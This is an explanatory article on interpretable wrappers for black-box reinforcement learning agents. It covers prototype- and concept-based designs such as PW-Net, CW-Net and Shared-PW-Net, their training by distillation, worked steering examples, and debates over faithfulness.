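# Interpretable wrappers for black-box reinforcement learning agents

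## Black-box agents and what a wrapper is

An interpretable wrapper replaces the last layer of a trained neural network agent, such as one that drives a car, with a layer that makes decisions in terms a person can recognise. Most of the network stays unchanged. The new layer may compare the present situation with stored examples, or it may score the situation on named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) proposed an example-based wrapper, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net). A later wrapper that uses named concepts, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), ran on a real self-driving car and appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

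Both designs respond to the difficulty of verifying or predicting what a neural agent will do. Such agents can play games and control robots well, but Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty often keeps them out of real use.

### Reinforcement learning, with a racing car

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Saulières (2026) describes the cycle in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives information called the state and chooses an action. It then arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. The rewards from one complete run, or episode, add up to the return, and the aim of training is to find the behaviour that makes the return as large as possible.

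*Car Racing*, a game from Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, illustrates these terms. The player sees a car from above, on a track that the game generates anew for each episode. The state is a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers. The action is three numbers for steering (−1 is full left, +1 is full right), gas and brake. The agent loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1000/*N* points for each track tile the car visits for the first time, where *N* is the number of tiles on the track. If the car strays far off the track, the agent loses 100 points and the episode ends. An agent that covers the whole track in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points.

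These rules do not mention bends or braking points. A trained agent that slows down before a corner does so because this led to a higher score during training, and no one wrote the reason down.

The policy is the rule that links states to actions, written π(*s*) = *a*, where *s* is the state and *a* is the action. Some policies instead give a probability for each action. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

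For a very small problem, the policy could be a table with one row per state. Such a table is impossible for *Car Racing*, where the number of possible pictures of that size has more than 66,000 digits, so the policy is a neural network instead. PPO, a common training method described in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), alternates between letting the agent play for a while and changing the network's weights to make the actions that brought in reward more likely. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, by Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, adds a wrapper to a *Car Racing* agent trained with PPO.

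### The encoder, the embedding and the last layer

Wrappers rely on a fact about how most neural policies end. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, split the trained policy into two parts:

*z* = *f*(*s*)

*a* = *Wz* + *b*

The encoder *f* consists of every layer except the last. It turns the state *s* into a list of numbers *z*, called the embedding. The last layer multiplies *z* by a table of weights *W* and adds a list of constants *b* to produce the action.

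In the game-playing agents of *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, the image-processing layers produce 3,136 numbers for each screen, and two layers of 64 units each follow. (That study calls only the image-processing layers the "encoder"; the wrapper literature uses the word for everything up to the last layer.) A racing agent built similarly would have an embedding of 64 numbers, and *W* would hold 64 weights for each of the three actions, 192 in all. The steering command would be a sum of 64 products plus a constant. In games with a fixed set of moves, such as Pong, the last layer computes one score per move, and the agent usually takes the highest-scoring move.

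That last step uses the same arithmetic as linear regression, which *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) lists among the classic interpretable models. The difficulty is interpreting the numbers that the layer adds up. If the steering weight on the seventeenth number of the embedding is −0.8, for example, a higher seventeenth number pushes the car to the left. This is useless to anyone who doesn't know what the seventeenth number stands for.

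Training for return does not give any single number in the agent's embedding *z* a meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the same problem in language models to the training objective, which optimises prediction without creating explanatory variables tied to that prediction. For any invertible matrix *M*, we can build a second RL agent whose encoder outputs *Mz* instead of *z* and whose last layer uses *WM*⁻¹ instead of *W*. Since (*WM*⁻¹)(*Mz*) = *Wz*, the second agent takes the same action as the first in every state and earns the same return, even though *M* may have blended all 64 numbers together. One agent could have a number that tracks the curve of the road while the other spreads that information across its whole embedding, and their scores would be identical. The architecture and training algorithm may favour one version, but the reward does not.

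A trained neural agent contains an unlabeled embedding and a table of weights that refers only to that embedding. It is a black box in the sense that we can see all its numbers but cannot read the reasons for its actions from them.

### Post hoc explanation and interpretability by design

Researchers have approached black boxes in two ways. Post hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, often by creating an additional model, according to the definition Milani and colleagues use. Other researchers build models that are interpretable by design, meaning that people can understand them directly, such as small decision trees. A tree for the racing game might contain the rule "if the road ahead bends sharply and speed is high, brake". The path through the tree's branches explains the action and is also how the tree computed it.

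The two camps disagree mainly over faithfulness, which means that an explanation accurately reflects what produced the decision. Madsen and colleagues warn that a false but convincing explanation gives people unfounded confidence. The by-design camp holds that only models built to be explained can be explained. The post hoc camp considers that restriction unnecessary, and practical considerations support it. Companies prefer off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, while most researchers focus only on predictive performance, so interpretable models always lag behind. Anyone who has already paid to train a good driving agent would also rather explain it than start again.

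Each of the two definitions combines two ideas, whether the explanation comes before or after training and whether it lies on the path that leads to the decision. In a decision tree trained from scratch, the explanation comes early and lies on the path, whereas a picture that highlights the important pixels of a finished network comes late and lies off it. Most definitions do not separate the two ideas because they so often go together, but a wrapper comes after training and still lies on the path to the decision.

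### Three conditions

A method counts as a wrapper if it meets three conditions. First, it keeps the encoder of a pretrained agent and freezes its weights. Second, it replaces the agent's last layer with a final stage that works in examples or named concepts. Third, the embedding *z* affects the action only through that stage, which computes a list of readable quantities *c* from *z* and then computes the action from *c*.

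The readable quantities in PW-Net are similarities between the present situation and stored situations, called prototypes, while those in CW-Net are scores for concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) applies CW-Net to a planner, the part of a self-driving car that selects the path to follow. The layer that CW-Net replaces there outputs a reward value, whereas the racing agent's last layer outputs steering, gas and brake, but the replacement works the same way.

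To train the new stage, Vamshi and Yang run the original agent in its environment and record the embedding and action at each step. They then adjust the new stage until its actions are close to the recorded ones. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called distillation. A concept-based wrapper also needs labelled situations to learn concepts such as "close to cyclist".

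The conditions are strict enough to exclude several close relatives.

| Technique | Keeps the agent's encoder, frozen | New final stage in examples or concepts | Decision passes through that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net and CW-Net | yes | yes | yes |
| Saliency map | yes, with the rest of the agent | no | no |
| Decision tree that imitates the agent | usually no | no, it works in rules | only if the tree takes over the driving |
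| Concept detector beside the agent | yes | no, it is an addition and the old last layer stays | no |
| Agent trained with prototypes from the start | no, there is no earlier agent | yes | yes |

A saliency map is an image that marks the regions that mattered for an action. One technique that Milani and colleagues describe in their survey blurs a patch of the input picture, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the picture. If blurring the inside edge of a bend changes the steering command a lot, the map highlights that edge. Making the map doesn't change how the agent drives. Milani and colleagues also report the criticism that conclusions drawn from saliency are highly subjective, because the viewer can see that the edge mattered but must guess how.

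The decision tree is a harder case because it too comes from distillation. Researchers call such a tree a surrogate, meaning a separate, simple model trained to imitate the whole agent. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates of a policy, about half of them trees, and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. *ReShap* (2026), a current example of the surrogate approach, runs the trained policy for a number of episodes and records every state it visits with the action it takes. It then calculates how much each feature contributed to each choice and fits decision trees and regressions to the full collection. The tree may agree with the agent nearly everywhere, but the agent still computes its actions in its own way, so a reader of the tree learns about "the approximated model, not the original policy", as Milani and colleagues put it.

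If the developers then let the tree drive, its branches would produce the actions, so the explanation would be exact, but it would explain a new driver. The same objection applies in weaker form to wrappers. A wrapper's similarities or concept scores account for what the wrapped agent does, but the original agent, with its old last layer, may have used the embedding differently. The two agents still share an encoder, so they have the same embedding for every state, whereas a surrogate that reads raw inputs shares only the original's behaviour. *ReShap* falls somewhere in between, since its trees read the output of an image-processing network instead of raw pixels. However, a branch that tests one of those outputs explains little unless someone has established what the output means.

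A detector that runs beside the agent comes closest to being a wrapper without qualifying as one. Developers could train a classifier that reads the embedding and shows "sharp bend ahead: 0.9" on a display, while the old last layer goes on choosing the action. This cannot make the driving worse, but the action doesn't depend on the classifier's output. The classifier could be right about the bend while the agent brakes because of the speed indicator that the game draws at the bottom of the picture. Kenny and colleagues consider this arrangement in their paper on the self-driving car and accept that it "may be less faithful". The third condition excludes it.

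Finally, developers can train an agent with prototypes from the start. *This State Looks Like That* presents ProtoSAC, which builds prototypes into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own probability distribution over actions, and the agent blends these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC makes decisions much as a wrapper does, but the paper contrasts it with methods that depend on pretrained black boxes. It is not a wrapper because it isn't built around an existing agent, so there is no original behavior for it to match.

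Using prototypes does not by itself make a method a wrapper. *ProtoX* explains an agent through prototypical states, but it imitates the agent from outside with its own encoder, and its abstract describes it as a post hoc policy explainer.

### Why one method carries both labels

Researchers disagree on whether to call wrappers interpretable by design or post hoc. The abstract of the PW-Net paper describes an "interpretable-by-design" agent, while Vamshi and Yang write that PW-Net provides post hoc interpretability. In the CW-Net paper, Kenny and colleagues apply both terms to their own method. Wrappers are post hoc in that they are added after the agent has been trained for return alone, and interpretable by design in that the action is computed through their readable quantities.

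An example from medical imaging shows how little may separate the labels. Networks that classify images often end by averaging their feature maps (grids of numbers that still follow the layout of the image) and then weighting the averages to get a score for each diagnosis. A well-known post hoc technique, the class activation map, applies the same weights to the grids before averaging, which yields a heat map of the regions that count towards a diagnosis. Both operations are linear, so their order makes no difference to the score. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, therefore rebuilt the end of a trained network so that it weights first and averages second. They retrained nothing, and the network kept its performance, with 95.3% accuracy at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The heat map now sits on the decision path, and the paper calls the result interpretable by design. It is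 also, as they state, identical to the post hoc map. A doctor who looks at it learns exactly what the old map would have shown. The label "by design" records where an explanation sits, and that is worth having, but it is no measure of how much the explanation tells anyone. (This network is not a wrapper in the sense defined above, since it explains in regions of an image and not in examples or concepts.)

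Wrappers would not qualify for the label under stricter definitions. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reserves it for methods that avoid a black box from the start, and a wrapper begins with one. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that authors disagree even about models that acquire their explanations during training. Some call these models inherently interpretable, but the survey keeps that term for models that need no special intervention to be understood. Madsen and colleagues make the more useful point that many supposedly interpretable networks are only partly interpretable, because designers constrain one component and leave the layers that feed it opaque.

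A wrapper is interpretable by design from the embedding onwards, but the step from the state to the embedding is still a black box. For example, when a wrapped racing agent brakes because the current state closely resembles a stored picture of a left-hand bend, the resemblance did cause the braking, but it is still unclear why the encoder placed the two pictures close together. They may share a bend, a patch of grass in one corner, or a speed reading.

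### The claim and its three parts

Wrapper developers make the strong claim that their method makes the agent understandable without reducing its performance. This claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

First, the wrapped agent should perform as well as the original. Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net does not worsen performance relative to black-box agents. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, which Tomov (2026) wrote for Motional, the company whose car carried CW-Net, reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs from that of top driving algorithms by less than 1%. Performance is usually measured by return. Fidelity, another measure, is how closely the new agent's actions match the old agent's, and the two measures can diverge. A wrapped car might steer a little differently in every frame and still finish with the same score. Or it might match the original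 almost perfectly until one small error put it on the grass, a situation that never came up when the original drove and for which the new stage has no training data.

The second part is that the explanations are faithful. Tomov states that CW-Net's concepts directly determine how the car drives and are "causally faithful" in that sense. The third condition guarantees this, but it does not guarantee that the labels are right. In the racing game, for example, an action is only three numbers, so a final stage with three concept scores could pass through the original's steering, gas and brake values under the names "bend", "obstacle" and "straight road". The copy would match the original perfectly and every decision would pass through the scores, but the names would be meaningless. In milder cases, called concept leakage, a score carries information that its label does not mention. Good performance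 is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful, and pressure to match the original closely may even encourage leakage.

The third part is that the explanations help people. Kenny and colleagues report a user study in which PW-Net supported better trust calibration (trusting the agent when it deserves trust and doubting it when it does not) and better task performance than standard explanations did. MIT News describes road tests in which CW-Net helped safety drivers predict the car's behavior more accurately, and a larger online simulation study with non-experts that gave similar results. The explanations should improve a person's mental model, meaning the beliefs about how the agent works that the person uses to predict its next move. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to do this, for example if it consists of two nearly identical pictures of a road and the viewer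 cannot tell which similarity affected the agent's decision. Researchers can test this by showing the explanations to some people but not others and comparing how often each group correctly predicts the agent's next move.

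## Wrappers that compare situations with examples

PW-Net adapts its decision method from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), an image classifier introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). ProtoPNet is designed to give the kind of reason a birdwatcher would, such as that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of other clay-coloured sparrows. PW-Net applies this idea to actions, so the car steers right because the situation looks like a stored example of a right turn.

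### ProtoPNet and the birds

ProtoPNet begins with the image-processing layers of an ordinary image classifier, which turn a 224 by 224 pixel photo into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one region of the photo. The network also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in their data, or 2,000 in total.

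To classify a new photo, ProtoPNet measures the distance from each prototype to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score, which is higher when the distance is smaller. It keeps only the highest of each prototype's 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype's feature appears anywhere in the photo. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. For example, a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored head of that species and 4.392 against a stored wing, and the network classified it correctly. Each prototype's highest score comes from a particular cell, so the explanation can mark the head in the new photo and show the stored head beside it.

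Training first adjusts the image-processing layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at +1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The training objective rewards a photo for having at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species, and penalises cells that lie close to prototypes of other species. After this stage a prototype is still only a list of numbers, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest cell from a training photo of the same species, which gives every prototype a picture. They prove that, under certain conditions, this replacement doesn't change a correct and sufficiently confident classification. Finally, they adjust the last layer and push the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments like "it is a woodpecker because it isn't a sparrow".

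On cropped bird photos, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. It was more accurate with two of the six base networks.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models with this design, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful, representative parts of the data. However, the prototypes do not automatically show meaningful parts. Chen and colleagues report that some learned prototypes had closest matches from several species. They found that these usually showed background and removed them from the network.

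### What changes for an agent

ProtoPNet can't serve as a wrapper without changes, because it trains its image-processing layers and a wrapper has to leave the agent's encoder alone. ProtoPNet also only picks a class, such as a species, while an agent may have to output an amount, such as how far to turn the wheel. Kenny and colleagues kept the comparison with prototypes and changed most of the rest.

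In PW-Net, a person chooses the prototypes. *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a page on the software index Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the notes that the developers published with their code. The notes list four prototypes for the racing game, which the developers defined before training: "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake". According to Vamshi and Yang, a version that learned its prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, performed noticeably worse than the original agents.

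A PW-Net prototype is also a whole situation. The embedding *z* is a single list of numbers for the entire state, with no grid of cells, so PW-Net gives one score for the whole picture of the track and cannot mark the part that produced the resemblance, as ProtoPNet can with the bird's head. A prototype can also consist of several pictures. The agent that Borzillo and colleagues wrapped for the video game Pong receives several consecutive frames at once, so they describe each Pong prototype with four states. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving.

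### From state to action

In the formulas below, *i* is an action and *j* is one of that action's prototypes. In the racing game, steering has two prototypes ("right turn" and "left turn"), and gas and brake have one each. PW-Net computes an action as follows.

1. The frozen encoder turns the current state into the embedding, *z* = *f*(*s*).
2. A separate small network for each action and prototype, called a projection, turns the embedding into a new list of numbers, *z*(*i*,*j*) = *h*(*i*,*j*)(*z*).
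3. The prototype state passes through the same encoder and the same projection, which gives the list *p*(*i*,*j*).
4. The wrapper computes the squared distance *d*² between *z*(*i*,*j*) and *p*(*i*,*j*) and converts it into a similarity score, sim(*i*,*j*) = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)).
5. The action is a weighted sum of the scores, *a*′(*i*) = Σ *W*′(*i*,*j*) · sim(*i*,*j*), taken over the prototypes *j* of that action.

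The similarity formula comes from ProtoPNet, and its constant *ε* prevents division by zero. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) sets *ε* to 0.00001 in a network that follows the PW-Net design and schedules a solar plant's batteries and hydrogen store. With that value and natural logarithms, a state that coincides with the prototype scores about 11.5. The score falls to 4.6 at *d*² = 0.01, to 0.69 at *d*² = 1 and to 0.01 at *d*² = 100, and it never drops below zero. A close match therefore dominates the decision, while a distant prototype adds almost nothing. The score is also more sensitive to changes in distance near the prototype. Reducing *d*² by 0.05 adds 0.18 to the score if *d*² was 0.25, but only 0.003 if it was 4.

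The projections determine which situations count as close. Borzillo and colleagues describe each projection as a single linear layer, which multiplies the embedding by a table of weights and adds constants. The developers' notes instead describe small multilayer networks. In the linear case, the constants cancel in the subtraction, so *d*² depends only on the difference between the two embeddings, after the weights have stretched some parts of that difference and shrunk others. The projection for "brake" might magnify differences in speed and ignore the direction of the bend, while the projection for "left turn" might do the opposite. Xiong and colleagues favour several projections because each can extract the information relevant to its own action.

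A single shared projection would also link the scores of different manoeuvres. Suppose the car enters a left bend at speed, and its state is 0.5 from both the "left turn" and "brake" prototypes. In a shared space, the prototypes are then at most 1 apart, so every state within 0.5 of "left turn" is within 1.5 of "brake" and has a braking score of at least 0.37. The car would brake in every left bend that closely resembled the "left turn" example, at any speed. With a separate projection for each prototype, a state can be close to "left turn" in one space and far from "brake" in another.

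### Training the projections

PW-Net learns by distillation from the original agent's recorded states and actions. In the pseudocode given by Xiong and colleagues, the program goes through the recordings in batches. For each batch, it computes the wrapper's actions by the five steps above, then the loss, which measures how far these actions are from the recorded ones. Gradient descent then adjusts only the projections, changing their weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

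Each adjustment also moves the prototypes. The prototype state, for example one particular frame of a right-hand bend, stays the same, but the projections applied to it have changed, so the program recomputes the lists *p*(*i*,*j*) for every batch. After training, it stores the final lists so that the car does not have to encode the example frames again while it drives. Training the wrapper is short compared with training an agent. Vamshi and Yang train it for ten passes through the recordings, with no further practice in the environment.

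| Part | Source | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder *f* | the original agent | frozen |
| Prototype states | a person chooses them | fixed |
| Projections *h*(*i*,*j*) | distillation from the original agent | learned |
| Prototype lists *p*(*i*,*j*) | the encoder and projections, applied to the prototype states | change along with the projections |
| Similarity formula | ProtoPNet | fixed |
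| Weights *W*′ | a person sets them by hand | fixed |

The learned part is larger than the layer it replaces. If the embedding has 64 numbers and each projection turns them into a list of 50, one projection holds 3,200 weights and the four projections in the racing game hold 12,800. The agent's old last layer held 192. A person can read the four examples and their weights, but these rely on the new projections, which are no more readable than the old layer was.

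The training objective rewards matching the original agent, but Xiong and colleagues say they don't expect an exact replica and deliberately want some divergence, so that the network learns a new policy based on its prototypes. Vamshi and Yang likewise suggest that a wrapper that does not fully mimic the original may generalise better in some cases. Allowing divergence is sensible for anyone who wants a good driver with readable reasons. It is less helpful to someone who wants to understand the agent they already have, because when the wrapper decides differently from that agent, its reasons cannot be the agent's.

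### A steering decision

Suppose the car is approaching a bend and, after the projections, its state lies at a squared distance of 0.25 from "right turn" and 4 from "left turn". The right-turn score is log(1.25 / 0.25), or about 1.61, and the left-turn score is log(5 / 4), or about 0.22. (*ε* is too small to affect these figures.) Positive steering values turn the car right, so "right turn" has a weight of +1 and "left turn" has a weight of −1. The steering command is therefore 1.61 − 0.22 = 1.39, a right turn.

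The game uses steering values between −1 and +1, so 1.39 is too large. The PW-Net variant by Borzillo and colleagues passes the steering sum through tanh, which squeezes any number into that range. It turns 1.39 into 0.88, a hard right but not full lock.

As the state moves nearer to "left turn", the command changes sign.

| Situation | *d*² to "right turn" | Score | *d*² to "left turn" | Score | Steering | After tanh |
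|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to "right turn" | 0.25 | 1.61 | 4 | 0.22 | +1.39 | +0.88 |
| Between the two, slightly closer to "left turn" | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Close to "left turn" | 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.61 | −1.39 | −0.88 |
| Far from both | 9 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Very close to both | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0 | 0 |

For the situation at the top of the table, a display could show the two stored frames with this sentence:

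> The car is steering right because the current situation resembles this example of a right turn (similarity 1.61) much more than this example of a left turn (similarity 0.22).

The sentence uses "the present situation" because the score covers everything in the embedding, so it doesn't support a more specific claim about "the road ahead".

The last two rows show why the explanation should include the scores. The car drives straight on in both, in one because nothing in the situation resembles a turn, and in the other because two strong and opposite resemblances cancel out. In the second case, a small change in the state could turn the car either way, which a safety driver would want to know but could not tell from the steering command alone.

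The same numbers can illustrate training. Suppose the original agent's recorded steering in the top row was only +0.5, and ignore tanh for simplicity. The wrapper's 1.39 is then too high. If the left-turn score stays at 0.22, the right-turn score has to fall to 0.72, so the projection for "right turn" must increase the squared distance from 0.25 to about 0.94. Training makes thousands of small corrections like this one to the same few projections, so correcting the output for one frame may make it worse for another.

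### Why a person sets the weights

For the racing game, *W*′ is a table with three rows (steering, gas, brake) and four columns (the prototypes). A natural choice has four nonzero entries: +1 and −1 for the two turns in the steering row, +1 for "accelerate" in the gas row and +1 for "brake" in the brake row. With these weights, each similarity score is the size of that prototype's contribution to the action. A score of 1.61 for "right turn" moves the steering 1.61 to the right and doesn't affect the gas or brake.

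Training could easily set these weights too, and the wrapper might then match the original agent more closely. Xiong and colleagues decided against this because learned weights could link each prototype to several actions in undesirable ways. Suppose training gave "right turn" a weight of 0.6 on steering, −0.3 on gas and 0.4 on brake. A high score for that prototype would then turn the car, ease off the gas and brake at the same time, so knowing that a situation looked like a right turn would no longer be enough to predict what the car was about to do. Training could even give "left turn" a positive weight on steering. The weighted sum might still produce the correct action, but a resemblance to a left turn would steer the car right.

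Fixed weights also influence what the projections learn. When the weight of "right turn" is +1 and that of "left turn" is −1, training can reproduce a right turn only by moving the state nearer to "right turn" or further from "left turn". Chen and colleagues fixed their last layer during the first stage of training for a similar reason. If a bird's features lie too close to another species' prototype, the fixed negative weight lowers the score for the correct species, which raises the loss. They adjusted the weights afterwards, whereas PW-Net's weights never change.

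The fixed weights determine how similarity to an example affects the car, but what counts as similar still depends on the encoder and the projections.

### What the design assumes

PW-Net relies on a person being able to name the agent's manoeuvres and find a good example of each. This is easy in the racing game, because most people know what a right turn looks like.

Xiong and colleagues could write the examples for the energy plant they studied themselves, because its state consists of a few named quantities, such as the electricity price, the solar output and the charge in the battery. The prototype for charging the battery has a low price, high solar output and little charge, and the one for discharging has a high price, low solar output and a full battery. The battery's power has weights of +1 and −1 on these two prototypes, as steering does on the two turns. An operator can check such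 examples against common sense without knowing anything about neural networks.

Other agents have no such vocabulary. In *Humanoid Standup*, a simulated body has to get up off the floor, and the agent sets 17 continuous controls for its joints from a long list of numbers. Vamshi and Yang consider it impractical to pick prototypes by hand there without special tools or expertise. A person would have to recognise a typical case of, say, a strong twist at one hip from the numbers alone. For several environments whose states are not pictures, they start from the action instead. They define an ideal action with one control at +1 or −1 and all the others at 0, then find the recorded step closest to it. This always yields an example, but a person may learn nothing from looking at it.

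The choice of prototype matters because a prototype's score in its own frame is fixed. When the current state is the prototype state, the two lists are identical, so *d*² is 0 and the score is 11.5, whatever the projection does. If someone picks, as "right turn", a frame in which the original agent was steering left, the wrapper will never steer left in that frame, however long the training lasts, because the "left turn" score cannot exceed 11.5 either. For the same reason, good prototypes show a manoeuvre at full strength. If the original agent steered at only +0.3 in the "right turn" frame, the wrapper will still steer close to full lock there unless the frame also scores very high for "left turn".

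Different people may also choose different examples. Vamshi and Yang write that human-selected examples are costly to obtain, hard to scale and often inconsistent from one environment to another. They could not faithfully reproduce the survey of people that produced the racing and Pong prototypes in the PW-Net paper, so they reused the published results for those two games. Anyone who repeats the experiment with other examples gets a different wrapper, with different explanations, for the same agent.

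Still, people can examine an actual example. In their later paper on the self-driving car, Kenny and colleagues point out that a wrapper based on types of scenario can report that a scene counts as "approaching stopped vehicle" but cannot explain why. A stored frame does not fully explain this either, because people cannot see why the projection matched the two scenes, but a driver can compare them and see that both have, for instance, a large dark shape in the lane. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining examples and types in one system. Borzillo and colleagues, and Vamshi and Yang, kept the examples but replaced the person who picks them with an algorithm that draws the prototypes from the agent's own recordings.

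## Where the examples come from

Someone has to pick PW-Net's examples, which limits the agents it can wrap. Four frames are enough for the racing game. The Farama Foundation's page for *Humanoid Standup* lists a state of 348 numbers and 17 controls, each running from −0.4 to +0.4. A joint can twist either way, so a person following the same method would need 34 examples, one for each control in each direction. The simulator can draw the body, but a drawing of a figure half off the floor doesn't show which joint the agent is about to twist.

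Several methods take their examples from recordings of the agent. Distillation already needs these recordings, so these methods require no extra data collection. They differ in how they select the examples.

### Averages and cluster centres

The simplest method groups the recorded embeddings by action and uses each group's average, or class mean, as a prototype. In Pong, where the agent has six actions, this produces six prototypes almost instantly.

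Vamshi and Yang object that outliers distort a mean, and that a mean misrepresents a class containing several kinds of situation. Suppose the agent brakes before both left and right bends, and one number in the embedding is near −1 for left bends and near +1 for right bends. In the class mean, that number is about 0, which may suit a straight road better than either bend. A mean is also a list of numbers with no picture to show a driver. A medoid, the recorded state with the smallest total distance to the others in its class, has a picture, but that picture still has to represent both bends.

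k-means clustering copes better with mixed classes. It starts with *k* centres, assigns every embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the centres settle. With *k* = 2, the braking class could get one centre near −1 and another near +1. These centres are still averages, however, and have no pictures either.

The results for these methods are hard to reconcile. In Vamshi and Yang's tests, k-means prototypes scored just below zero in the racing game, where the original agent scored about 220, and produced no meaningful policy in *Humanoid Standup*. Yet class means, which they used there as a stand-in for hand-picked prototypes, matched the original agent's return. A k-means centre is the class mean when there is one cluster per class, so the two baselines must have differed in some other way. The paper also describes each stand-in prototype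 as the recorded step closest to an idealised action, so either method may have produced the good score.

### Learning the examples along with the task

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier, learns its prototypes during training. Kenny and colleagues tried the same for agents in a variant called PW-Net*. The code notes on Ecosyste.ms list this variant as a baseline beside k-means. Two later papers use the name PW-Net* but describe the network differently.

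In the version Borzillo and colleagues tested in 2023, all the prototypes share one projection, and training adjusts both the prototypes and the final weights. They replace each learned prototype with the nearest real state only once, when training ends. Vamshi and Yang instead describe a joint objective that adds a clustering loss and a separation loss to the task objective. In ProtoPNet, these two terms keep photos close to their own species' prototypes and away from those of other species, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists them under the same names.

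PW-Net* did badly in both papers. In the racing game, it scored about 112 in Borzillo and colleagues' paper and about −10 in Vamshi and Yang's, while the original agent scored close to 220 in both. Neither figure is the score of a single, well-defined method.

The late swap of learned prototypes for real states is one likely cause of trouble. Suppose a state lies 0.1 from a learned prototype, so that *d*² is 0.01 and the similarity score is 4.62. If the nearest real state lies 0.5 from the learned prototype, the distance after the swap is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score drops to between 1.33 and 1.98. A classifier still gives the correct answer as long as the right species has the highest total, but if an agent outputs a steering angle, any change in the score changes the angle.

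Borzillo and colleagues tested this with another variant, PW-Net**, which repeats the swap during training so that the rest of the network can adapt to real states. The mean squared error between the wrapper's actions and the original agent's fell from 344 to 2.9, but the return stayed at 112. Late swapping therefore explains the extreme outputs but not the poor driving.

### A shared pool of prototypes

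Borzillo and colleagues' method, Shared-PW-Net, is based on ProtoPool, an image classifier that Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. ProtoPNet gives each species its own prototypes, which is wasteful when species look alike, such as the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which are both mostly yellow. ProtoPool keeps one pool of prototypes and lets species share them. With one base network, it reached 80.3% accuracy on the bird photos with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5% for ProtoPNet with 1,655.

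Shared-PW-Net applies this to actions. Each action has a fixed number of slots, and each slot has to end up holding one prototype from the pool. The network first passes the embedding through a single projection, giving *z*′. A slot's score is then a weighted sum over the whole pool:

*g* = Σ *q*(*i*) · sim(*z*′, *p*(*i*))

Here *p*(*i*) is the *i*-th prototype, sim is PW-Net's similarity formula, and *q*(*i*) is that prototype's share of the slot. The final layer turns the slot scores into actions.

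A readable slot needs one share of 1 and the rest at 0. Gradient descent cannot learn such a hard choice directly, because a small change in the shares usually leaves the winner the same and gives training no slope to follow. The Gumbel-Softmax method makes the choice gradual:

*y*(*i*) = exp((*q*(*i*) + *η*(*i*)) / *τ*) / Σ exp((*q*(*m*) + *η*(*m*)) / *τ*)

The sum runs over all prototypes *m* in the pool, and the slot uses the values *y* as its shares. The *η* terms are random numbers, which let training try out different prototypes. The temperature *τ* controls how sharp the choice is. Leaving out the random numbers, a slot with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three prototypes behaves like this:

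| Temperature *τ* | Share of A (0.5) | Share of B (0.3) | Share of C (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Borzillo and colleagues lower *τ* from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the recordings, so each slot starts as a blend and ends with a single prototype.

Without a further constraint, all the slots of one action could settle on the same prototype. An orthogonality penalty discourages this. For each pair of slots belonging to the same action, it adds

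⟨*q*₁, *q*₂⟩ / (‖*q*₁‖ · ‖*q*₂‖)

to the loss. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares. It is 1 if both slots hold the same prototype and 0 if they hold different ones. Slots with shares (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) overlap partly and add 0.5. The penalty does not compare slots of different actions, so steering and braking can still share a prototype.

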